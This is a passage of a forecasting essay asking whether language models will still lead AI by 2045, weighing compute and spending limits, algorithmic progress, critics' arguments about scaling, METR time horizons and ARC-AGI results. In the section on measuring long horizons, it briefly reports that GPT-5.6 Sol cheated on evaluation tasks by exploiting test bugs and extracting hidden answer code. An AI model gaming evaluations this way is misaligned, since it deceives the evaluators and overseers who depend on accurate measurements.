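Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, investment in hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5, and better algorithms achieve about three times as much with the same computation. They round the product, 11.25, down to ten.

Investment will be the first of the three to slow. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026), Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. That is roughly $740 billion in total, some of it for things other than AI. The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, by the count of Tom's Hardware, so their spending is growing 1.8 times a year. At that rate it would reach

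$$\$740\text{ billion}\times 1.8^{9}\approx \$147\text{ trillion}$$

in 2035. The whole world currently produces about $120 trillion a year. At Genewein and colleagues' faster rate of 2.5, spending would pass that level in 2032. Nobody expects either to happen, of course. Long before then, investment will have to slow to something like the growth of the economy, and even a generous ceiling of 5% of current world output, or $6 trillion a year, would bind by 2030.

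By the 2040s, continued scaling would have to come from hardware and algorithms. Chinchilla's formula can be used to estimate roughly how much such scaling matters, if effective compute reduces loss the same way physical compute does.

| What is still improving | Growth in effective compute per year | Time to halve the avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | 11.25 times | 1.6 years |
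| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5 times | 2.6 years |
| Hardware alone | 1.5 times | 9.6 years |

If spending stopped growing, progress would slow by less than half. If algorithms also stopped improving, nearly two decades of progress would bring only about as much improvement as three years at today's pace. The case for language models still leading in the 2040s therefore depends heavily on whether algorithms keep improving once spending levels off.

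### Chips, power and text

Hardware may not keep improving by 1.5 times a year either. At that rate, it would deliver about 2,200 times as much computation per dollar in 2045 as it does now. The price of computation has fallen at about this rate for six decades, so there is precedent for another two. But much of the past gain came from Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip of a given price doubled about every two years. Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* explains that, depending on the measure, this trend has either already stalled or will soon reach physical limits. Designers can still get more computation per dollar from specialised chips, at least for a while.

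Chip supply is a nearer problem. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of them, so their production can't keep growing by displacing phone chips. New factories need lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. 80,000 Hours considers it possible that world chip production could grow only 20% a year from 2029, even with ASML at maximum output. With chips becoming 30% more efficient each year, the computation available for AI would then grow by a factor of about 1.5 a year, compared with three to five recently.

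Electricity could also become scarce. At current chip sales, AI would use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and another tenfold increase would take that to 40%. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that power and chip supplies would still allow a training run of about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations by 2030, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. These constraints limit how fast companies can build, and spending more can ease them, since electricity is only a small part of the cost of running a model. They make a slowdown likely around 2030, but they are only weak evidence against further growth in the 2040s.

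Text is different because developers can't increase the amount that people wrote in the past. In another 2024 estimate, Epoch AI put the usable stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. At Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take roughly 2.7 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations, at about six operations per parameter per token. 80,000 Hours expects training runs nearly that large by about 2028.

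Further pretraining on human text could stop improving models more than a decade before 2045. LLMs could still improve through reinforcement learning, which lets models produce their own training material, and their correct solutions can become data for the next model. This works best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming. If most training data in 2045 comes from models acting and being graded, the leading system might still be a neural network that writes text, but next-token prediction on human writing would be only the first stage of its training.

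### One large improvement and many small ones

Most progress in the 2040s has to come from better algorithms, so it matters how algorithms improved in the past. Genewein and colleagues credit many incremental changes that add up, and an older survey supports them. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes Katja Grace's work on chess, Go, physics simulation and other areas, where improvements tended to be incremental and to form a fairly smooth curve over the years. This record suggests that engineers could keep refining the transformer indefinitely.

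In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of the gain in training efficiency from 2012 to 2023, which an earlier estimate had put at 22,000 times. They removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested gave a gain of 7.9 times over an LSTM, the recurrent network that preceded the transformer, although multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7.

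They then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They could account for a gain of about 3,360 times by extending these trends to the computation used for notable models in 2023.

| Source of the gain | Size by 2023 | Share of the total |
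|---|---|---|
| Move from LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data (the Chinchilla rule) | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times | 12% |

The shares are of the logarithm of the total gain, because the gains multiply.

These figures rest on a long extrapolation. The models had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the fitted trends start at about 10<sup>16</sup> operations, while the conclusions apply to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>. The 352-fold figure is sensitive to how steeply LSTMs improve, and nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as transformers. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) mildly supports the method, finding that models of a few million parameters follow scaling laws if researchers tune them rigorously, though extrapolating from them requires care. Gundlach and colleagues also left out changes in training data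 and everything after 2023, including reasoning models. The exact percentages are not very reliable, but fairly large errors would not overturn the finding that the change of architecture outweighed the other improvements in the table.

Scale-dependent gains can also explain why progress looked smooth. If a design's advantage grows with computation, and computation grows steadily, measured efficiency rises every year even if nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the efficiency advantage of modern transformers over LSTMs grows 63% a year when the computation used in training runs grows about 4.1-fold a year. Their advantage over slightly older transformers does not grow. If computation grew only 1.5-fold a year, the advantage over LSTMs would grow about 15% a year.

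This undermines the assumption, in the middle row of the earlier table, that algorithms keep improving threefold a year after spending levels off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point about AI-run research. If better algorithms help only at large scale, a sudden leap in their quality can't come until there is enough computation to use them.

The finding counts both for and against the transformer. In its favour, none of the later refinements in these experiments seems to have changed how steeply language models improve with computation. Although thousands of researchers were looking for improvements, the transformer of 2023 scaled much like the one from 2017. Anyone who expects a successor needs to explain why researchers would find one now, after not finding one by 2023.

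But if refinements contribute so little, a laboratory that wants another hundredfold gain should look for a new architecture, and one success could quickly make the transformer obsolete. Such a design might be hard to recognise. Suppose it ties with the transformer in a test with 10<sup>20</sup> operations, and its relative efficiency grows by half with each tenfold increase in computation. At 10<sup>27</sup> operations it would be 17 times as efficient, but a researcher who saw only the small test would probably have dropped it. Scarce computation would therefore help keep the transformer dominant, because fewer laboratories could run the large tests that reveal a better design.

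### Chips that suit the winner

A better design might also lose because the available machines don't suit it. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at Google, uses the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it fits the existing hardware and software, not because it is better. Her main example of an idea delayed by hardware is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the late 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at the large matrix multiplications that deep networks need. Graphics chips designed for video games solved this problem. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later other researchers did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

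Capsule networks, a type of vision model, were unlucky in their hardware. They were designed to fix known weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as poor handling of rotated objects. Their unusual operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the standard chips for deep learning. It is hard to know whether capsule networks would have won on suitable chips because, as Hooker acknowledges, such counterfactuals are difficult to test.

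Specialised chips have become more important, and *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware built for transformers could hold back text diffusion. Text-diffusion models have so far reached the market anyway, partly because they can be transformers themselves. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can also influence hardware by writing algorithms for upcoming chips, which creates demand for them.

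Chip development cycles also limit how long hardware can help keep an AI design dominant. Hooker reported that a new chip took two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, and was economically worthwhile only if it was used for more than three years. At that pace, chip makers will go through about six generations by 2045. Existing chips could easily delay a successor to language models for five years, but they could hardly delay one until 2045.

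Today's chips are designed mainly for matrix multiplication. Hybrid models, text-diffusion models and world models all rely on it, so they can run on the same machines, perhaps with new low-level software. Spiking neurons or analog computing would need different machines. Existing hardware therefore favors the continued use of gradient descent in large networks much more than the continued use of attention.

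The money committed to data centres also ties developers to language models less than one might think. According to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026), the commitments of five large technology companies include leases of up to 30 years, which would run into the 2050s, but a data centre's land, buildings and power supply would serve a new architecture equally well. The same is true of trained weights. The Solar Open team changed its architecture even though it could reuse hardly any of the old model's parameters.

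### How LLMs absorb their rivals

Leading developers can usually add a rival idea to an LLM, so they rarely have to choose between the two. They have done this with mixture-of-experts layers, fixed-size memories and proof checkers. 80,000 Hours observes that a new driver of progress has appeared every year or two, often just as an older one was running out. For example, reasoning models became the new driver when gains from larger pretraining seemed to slow in 2024.

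Developers can easily add a rival's ideas to a pretrained LLM, which already has broad knowledge and many users. Suppose a start-up invents a better way for AI to remember. It would need to match everything else an LLM can do before customers switched, and a large laboratory could release a language model with a similar memory a year later. A rival therefore has to be better than the best LLM even after developers have copied whichever of its ideas they can.

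This argument is probably the best reason to expect some descendant of LLMs to lead in 2045. But developers can't simply add a method that needs a different learning principle, as a brain emulation would, and each method they do add changes the LLM a little. Absorbing rival methods is therefore evidence against the leading system still being a transformer, since replacing attention layer by layer is how a transformer would turn into something else. It preserves the leading companies and the product name better than it preserves the design.

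### Hooker's case against scale

Hooker is one of the best-known critics of scaling. Her paper *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) asked whether bigger is always better, and her later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues that it increasingly isn't. Small models now routinely beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker attributes much recent progress to techniques that add little training computation, such as fine-tuning on instructions, written reasoning and distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. She also stresses that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, and the evidence about particular tasks largely supports her.

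Her comparisons show that computation is not the only thing that matters, but not that size has stopped helping, because the small models are newer and had better data and training. A fair test would compare models of different sizes with the same data and training. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) distinguishes small models that are undertrained, and could catch up with more data, from those that never could. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 8 billion parameters could not get its loss below about 1.99 even with unlimited data of the same kind, while the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla reached 1.97. Distillation is also a poor example to use against scale, because someone has to train the larger model first.

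Events since have gone against the stronger reading of her essay. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, a sympathetic commentary, said that Hooker was either early to a great insight or "about to be very publicly wrong". In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos scored well above trend on a combination of benchmarks, and 80,000 Hours says the leading explanation is a much larger pretraining run. Hooker also has a financial interest in her view, as the large laboratories do in the opposite one. QOSHE's *Sara Hooker Raises $50M to Challenge A.I.’s Conventional Wisdom* (2026) reports that her start-up, Adaption Labs, is betting on better algorithms over scale.

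Hooker expects future progress from test-time compute, from synthetic data that developers can shape to their needs, and from better interfaces between people and AI. All of these can improve LLMs, so her argument isn't really about whether AI will still use language models. If she is right that algorithms will matter more than size, language models might lead for longer, because they would no longer need exponential growth in spending. But small teams could then afford to compete, and some would try other architectures.

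### If the money runs out

A financial crash could end the AI build-out long before shortages of chips or electricity do. The Next Web reports that the build-out has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their businesses bring in. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that the Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and noted that share prices depend on AI delivering the expected profits.

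The evidence on those profits is mixed. 80,000 Hours estimates that frontier AI brings in around $100 billion in annualised revenue, which has grown more than threefold a year for over four years. If that continued, revenue would reach $10 trillion by about 2030 and could fund much more investment. But Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's revenue was roughly flat in the two months to the end of November 2026, at about $50 billion a year. Two months is too short to show that growth has ended, but flat revenue for that long is enough to worry lenders.

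It is unclear whether a crash in the AI market would end language models' lead. Expert systems lost theirs in a market collapse, but they were expensive to maintain and often disappointing. Language models already do work that people pay for, and the trained weights would still exist after their owners went bankrupt. With less money for new training runs, the surviving companies would probably keep improving the models they had. But investors who had lost money on larger LLMs would be more open to cheaper designs, and bankrupt data centres would be selling computation at a discount to anyone who wanted to test them.

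## Which limits do critics say scaling cannot remove, and have those limits held?

Shortages of chips, money and text could slow progress in language models. Several well-known researchers make the stronger claim that LLMs lack something no amount of computation can provide. If they are right, a different kind of system will probably lead in the 2040s, despite the industry's investment in LLMs. Most of their arguments include predictions of particular failures, which we can now compare with what later models did.

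Critics mean different things by "scaling". Some meant larger pretraining runs, and developers have since added reward training, long reasoning and tools. If these additions removed a limit, that limit was real for the older method but gives little reason to expect a paradigm shift.

### Errors that compound

Yann LeCun's best-known argument is a short calculation. An LLM writes one token at a time and cannot take any of them back. Suppose each step carries a 1% chance of a slip from which the answer never recovers. If slips are independent, the chance of getting through *n* steps is

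$$P=(1-\varepsilon)^n,\qquad 0.99^{500}\approx 0.007$$

so a 500-step answer succeeds about 0.7% of the time. A slip also leaves the model continuing from a text unlike the ones it learned from, which should make the next slip more likely. LeCun concluded in 2023 that nobody could fix this without abandoning models that write token by token.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that the model never recovers from a mistake. If a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps and later repairs 95% of its mistakes, it makes a lasting one on only 0.05% of steps, and a 500-step task succeeds 78% of the time. A model can't erase a token, but it can write "that was wrong" and try again. Reasoning models do this often, and agents that write software also get error messages when their programs fail.

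METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete are the best public test. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to models. For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a person needs (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Ziegler and colleagues attributed the growth in horizons since 2019 mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

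If unrecoverable errors struck at a constant rate λ, success on a task of length *t* would be *e*<sup>−λ*t*</sup>, and the 50% and 80% horizons would always have the same ratio:

$$\frac{T_{50}}{T_{80}}=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.8}\approx 3.1$$

The Forecasting Research Institute cites METR's finding that the preview of Anthropic's Mythos had an 80% success horizon of 3.1 hours. LeCun's formula, which assumes a constant error rate, would then give 50% success at 9.6 hours and 32% at 16 hours. But METR measured a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, so the model did better on long tasks than the formula implies.

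This could mean that the model recovers from its errors. It could also reflect a mixture of tasks, some that the model can do at any length and others that it fails immediately, since such a mixture also makes average success fall more slowly. The shape of METR's fitted curve affects the ratio too. The change over time is harder to explain in these ways. The increase from 50 minutes to 16 hours is a factor of 19 in little more than a year, so developers have been cutting the error rate per hour of work very quickly, whatever its exact value.

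The tasks that AI can finish have kept getting longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays METR's findings that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length now doubles every 3.6 months. The findings come from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title includes the caveat that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

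Long time horizons are hard to measure. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, and only five of them take a person 16 hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In June METR (2026) could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model kept exploiting bugs in the tests. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Metavert reports a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR drops those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

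The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by at most 10%, although a systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but get steadily harder after that. Growth from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than growth from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The near-constant difficulty below 30 minutes is also some evidence against LeCun's argument, since a 30-minute task should offer far more chances for error than a 2-minute one.

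The Navier–Stokes proof took more than 100 billion tokens. A single unbroken chain of that length would have even odds of success only if unrecoverable errors were rarer than one in 140 billion tokens. No model is that reliable. But thousands of copies worked in parallel, so they could discard failed lines of thought, and a proof checker tested the result. LeCun's argument no longer proves that LLMs can't do long tasks, but it still applies to actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending money to a stranger.

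### Problems unlike the training data

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise only to cases close to their training examples. In one of his experiments, a small network learned to copy binary numbers from examples that were all even, and so ended in 0. Given the odd number 1111, it answered 1110, because training had taught its last output unit to produce only 0. A person would have guessed the rule "repeat whatever you see". Marcus concluded that a network needs built-in symbols and variables to apply a rule to every possible input.

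François Chollet, a former Google engineer, turned a similar worry into a series of tests. In 2019 he argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, and that the number of skills it already has is a poor guide to it. A model trained on most of the internet can pass an exam by recalling something similar, so Chollet designed puzzles that need very little knowledge and that no one could have seen before.

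In ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format, but several rules interact. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out how things behave, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

| Test | Earlier result | Result in the second half of 2026 |
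|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 24% (best contest entry, 2025) | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |

ARC Prize, which runs the tests, reports the scores for Claude Opus 5 in *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Models kept doing poorly on the first version for five years while developers made pretraining runs thousands of times larger. Then, in December 2024, a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% at about $20 a puzzle, and 87.5% with roughly 170 times the computation. Models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026. Chollet was right that larger pretraining runs alone would not be enough, but developers could add the missing part to a language model.

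The newest result, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. With the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,098. With a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, it scored 99.9% for $18,817. The standard harness gave 54.8% at the same effort setting as the 99.9% run, so about 45 percentage points depended on the system around the model, with no change to its weights.

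Astra also used about half as many actions as people did on average, and it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had set that baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more exploration than humans even after it could solve the games.

Astra's best run was still expensive. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for about 1,470 human attempts. The games are also deterministic and have fixed goals, and ARC Prize does not consider a near-perfect score to be proof of AGI. Developers can practise on similar games they make themselves, which makes the real ones less unfamiliar than they look.

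Astra won in a way that partly fits Marcus's view. Its notes described each scene in its own symbolic notation, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a separate set-up that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game and then added modules for combat and moving patrols. Astra needed symbols, much as Marcus would have expected, but it produced them itself, and nobody had to build them into its learning principle.

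### What one pass through the network can compute

Some limits have been proved mathematically. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, if it must answer without first writing out intermediate steps. If a widely believed assumption in complexity theory holds, such a transformer cannot even track the order of five objects through an arbitrarily long series of shuffles.

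The limit arises because each layer does many calculations in parallel, but the layers run one after another. A network can combine shuffles in pairs, then keep combining the results in pairs. A thousand shuffles take 10 rounds of this and a million take 20, so no fixed number of layers is enough for every length. The theorem is less restrictive in practice, because if each layer of Kimi K3 could manage one round, its 93 layers could combine far more shuffles than anyone could write down. A bigger problem is tasks with no known shortcut, such as scrambling a number a thousand times in a row, where each scramble needs the result of the one before.

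Written reasoning removes this restriction. After each shuffle, the model writes down the new order, then reads it back and applies the next shuffle, so the number of consecutive steps grows with the length of the text. In later work, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that such transformers can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, if the number of written steps may grow as any polynomial in the length of the input. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist. Training may not find them, and every written step takes computation.

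Models are also getting better at working without written steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that Astra, answering directly, probably has a 50% time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes, meaning it succeeds half the time on tasks that take people that long. The tasks were nearly too easy to give a confident estimate. An earlier study with the same tasks had predicted only that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028. Astra's improvement was especially clear on tasks whose steps must be done in order. That doesn't contradict the theorem, because the tasks had a limited length. OpenAI also hasn't published Astra's architecture, and the proof would not cover a network that loops through its layers several times.

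### Work that nobody can check quickly

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, therefore see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on such tasks and on open-ended ones. Unlike critics who say LLMs have stopped improving, they expect rapid progress to continue. They worry that models may become superb at mathematics and programming while remaining poor at deciding which questions are worth asking. When agents wrote research papers for their own project, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

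Other tests from late 2026 also found a gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR asked models to design AI evaluations and to score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments, and that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But it also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These two statements about evaluation design are hard to reconcile, and the second describes considerable progress.

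*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) presents OpenAI's data on its own agents. According to Udinmwen's summary, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They passed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Such code should be easier to test than a research idea, so the difficulty of checking can't fully explain where agents fail. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that its agents had reached the level of a research intern. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

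Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do at work. One popular extrapolation gave the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon for real work at OpenAI and 177 times the one at Google, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The gap for OpenAI shrinks to a factor of about 15 when its 12 minutes is compared with the 3.1 hours that METR measured for the Mythos preview in May, rather than with the extrapolation.

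That is still a big gap, but bad tasks make an 80% threshold much harder to reach. If 15% of the requests in an office are impossible or too vague to fulfil, a model has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam discusses impossible tasks among the objections to his comparison. Human employees would also do worse on this measure than people imagine.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replies in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (2026) that critics mistake AI being worse at some tasks for AI not improving at them. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, although its research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. He argues that checkability is a matter of degree, and that the usual training methods therefore still work on these tasks but take longer.

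A simple calculation supports him up to a point. If a grader picks the better of two answers only 60% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote of about 130 judgements will be right 99% of the time. Needing that many judgements makes training slow and expensive but not impossible. However, if all graders share the same bias, more judgements only make the model better at satisfying it. Whether the chasm closes therefore depends on whether errors in judging open-ended work are mostly independent or mostly shared. A fair number must be shared in scientific research, where good ideas have often looked foolish at first.

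There is much better evidence that the gap exists than that it is growing. Narayanan himself has written that the agents' limits in creativity and judgement could be overcome in the near future. Even a lag of five or ten years would matter little to a forecast for 2045, unless it is permanent.

### Skills that freeze when training ends

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that LLMs imitate what people have written when they should learn from the consequences of their own actions. He also objected that they stop learning once they are in use. Patel had compared working with an LLM to teaching the saxophone to a series of pupils, each of whom plays once and leaves, so that the teacher can only write instructions for the next one. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar complaint that a model can't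 be relied on to remember what it is told.

On this view, an AI worker will barely improve after its first day. Human employees often become useful only after months of small corrections.

When people say that models now have memory, they usually mean context or notes, neither of which changes the weights. A context of a million tokens is about 750,000 words, or 83 hours of continuous speech, so it could hold about two working weeks of conversation, far less than a career's worth. Notes can grow as long as there is disk space, but they contain only what the agent chose to record, and the agent has to find them again at the right moment.

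For facts, notes may be better than changed weights, because a manager can read and correct them. Skills are harder to pass on this way. Nobody learns to play the saxophone well from written instructions, however good, and many office skills are partly like this. But LLMs follow written instructions far better than a beginner with a saxophone does, so the comparison probably makes notes look less useful than they are.

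The ARC-AGI-3 results show how much a model can learn from context. With OpenAI's harness, Astra learned the rules of each unfamiliar game and used them well until the end, with its weights frozen. But each game is short, and the next one starts afresh. METR's tasks also start afresh, so neither test measures whether an agent gets better at a job over half a year.

Developers do change the weights between versions. As Cotra notes, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. A company that retrains its model that often can teach it a lot from all its users' experience. But the model learns what is useful to most users, so it is unlikely to learn the quirks of one office.

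*Frozen skills aren't general intelligence* (Bouchard, 2025) uses DeepMind's AlphaStar as an example of what a frozen system does badly. AlphaStar reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II, and then its win rate levelled off. Some leading players suspected that repeat opponents had worked out how to beat it, while AlphaStar could not adapt to them. A language model with good notes could at least describe a new tactic and look for a counter, but it wouldn't develop the reflexes that a human player gets from a hundred matches.

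### A child's words and a model's tokens

A child hears perhaps 100 million words, or about 130 million tokens, by the age of 13. A.X K2, an ordinary large model of 2026, was pretrained on 8.2 trillion tokens, about 60,000 times as many. That training gives the model far more knowledge than a 13-year-old has, including dozens of programming languages and most of medicine, so the ratio exaggerates the difference in learning efficiency. But few researchers doubt that people learn much more from each example than models do.

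Bouchard thinks AI needs too much data to learn for scaling to produce general intelligence. AlphaStar needed the equivalent of 60,000 years of play to learn StarCraft. Even a 35-year-old who had spent two-thirds of their life on the game would have played for only about 23 years, so people learn it more than 2,500 times as fast. More computation can't make up for this difference where the data don't exist. For example, hardly any recordings of psychotherapy are available, and negotiators don't publish what they say in private. Bouchard also cites Toby Ord's calculation that scaling up the reinforcement learning of LLMs by as much again would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year.

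In the November 2025 essay, Bouchard asked why trillions of generated tokens had not contained a single correct and novel idea in any scientific or technical field. The proofs of the following autumn clearly contain such ideas, so that objection no longer holds. They don't affect the point about learning speed, because a model can discover new mathematics after reading 60,000 times as much as a child.

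Sight can't be the main reason that people need so little language, because children who are blind from birth also learn to speak and reason. A common explanation is that children get most of their information from their senses. LeCun, who argues that AI should learn from video, has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about two megabytes a second through the eyes. That comes to 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, more than three times the text in A.X K2's pretraining, but most of it repeats what the eyes took in a moment before.

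Another reply is that evolution did the pretraining. Hundreds of millions of years of selection have shaped the structure brains start with, whereas a network starts from random numbers. This is surely part of the explanation, but the human genome holds only about 0.8 gigabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. The weights of A.X K2 take up about 1.4 terabytes at two bytes each, some 1,800 times as much. The genome can't hold a library's worth of knowledge, but it could encode a very good way of learning. If so, a much more efficient learning method is possible and AI researchers haven't found it yet.

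Defenders of LLMs can also argue that the inefficiency is confined to initial training. AlphaStar began with no knowledge of anything except StarCraft, while an adult who takes up the game already understands maps, armies and deception. It is fairer to compare people with a pretrained model, and on the ARC-AGI-3 games Astra needed less experience than people did. This is a good argument for short games that fit in the context, but it doesn't help much with skills that take a person years to acquire and that barely appear in the training data.

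### Where the limits stand

| Alleged limit | Status in December 2026 | What removed it, or would have to |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding error | Overtaken, except for actions nobody can undo | Reward training, tools and checking |
| Unfamiliar puzzles | Overtaken on all three ARC tests | Long reasoning and better handling of context |
| Fixed depth | Narrowed | Written reasoning |
| Open-ended work | Narrowed, with a clear gap remaining | Better ways to reward judgement |
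| Learning on the job | Narrowed by notes, standing for the weights | A training method that continues in use |
| Data efficiency | Standing | Possibly a new learning principle |

The first four entries in the last column all keep today's learning principle, and most also keep the architecture. Critics who thought larger pretraining runs would not be enough have mostly been right about these limits, but those who expected the missing pieces to require something other than a language model have mostly been wrong.

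Learning on the job and data efficiency may be the same problem. Gradient descent usually changes a network through a very large number of small adjustments, so a single correction from a manager is too little to teach it a skill. If developers make the adjustment large enough to matter, it tends to damage other skills. A method that let a network learn a lot from one example without this damage would solve much of both problems. It might add to gradient descent, which would count as an evolution, or replace it.

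Such a method would help least in mathematics and programming, where practice material is already easy to produce. It would be much more useful for a robot in an unfamiliar house, or for a company whose way of working is not in any training data. Benchmarks built from software tasks could therefore fail to show the early signs of a successor to the language model.

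## How is the language model itself being redesigned?

Developers could stop using the transformer and still build language models. They are replacing its parts one at a time, mostly to reduce the computation needed to process long texts, but they still train neural networks on text by gradient descent. Most of these changes affect only the architecture. Text diffusion also changes the training objective, and new kinds of memory could change how a model learns after its release.

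### Memory that grows and memory that doesn't

A transformer stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, because recomputing them for every new token would be wasteful. Take a model with 80 layers, each of which stores keys and values for 8 heads (attention operations that run in parallel), with 128 numbers per key or value. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, each token adds

$$2\times 80\times 8\times 128\times 2\text{ bytes}=327{,}680\text{ bytes}$$

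where the first 2 stands for keys and values. That is about 0.33 MB per token, or 328 GB for a single conversation of a million tokens.

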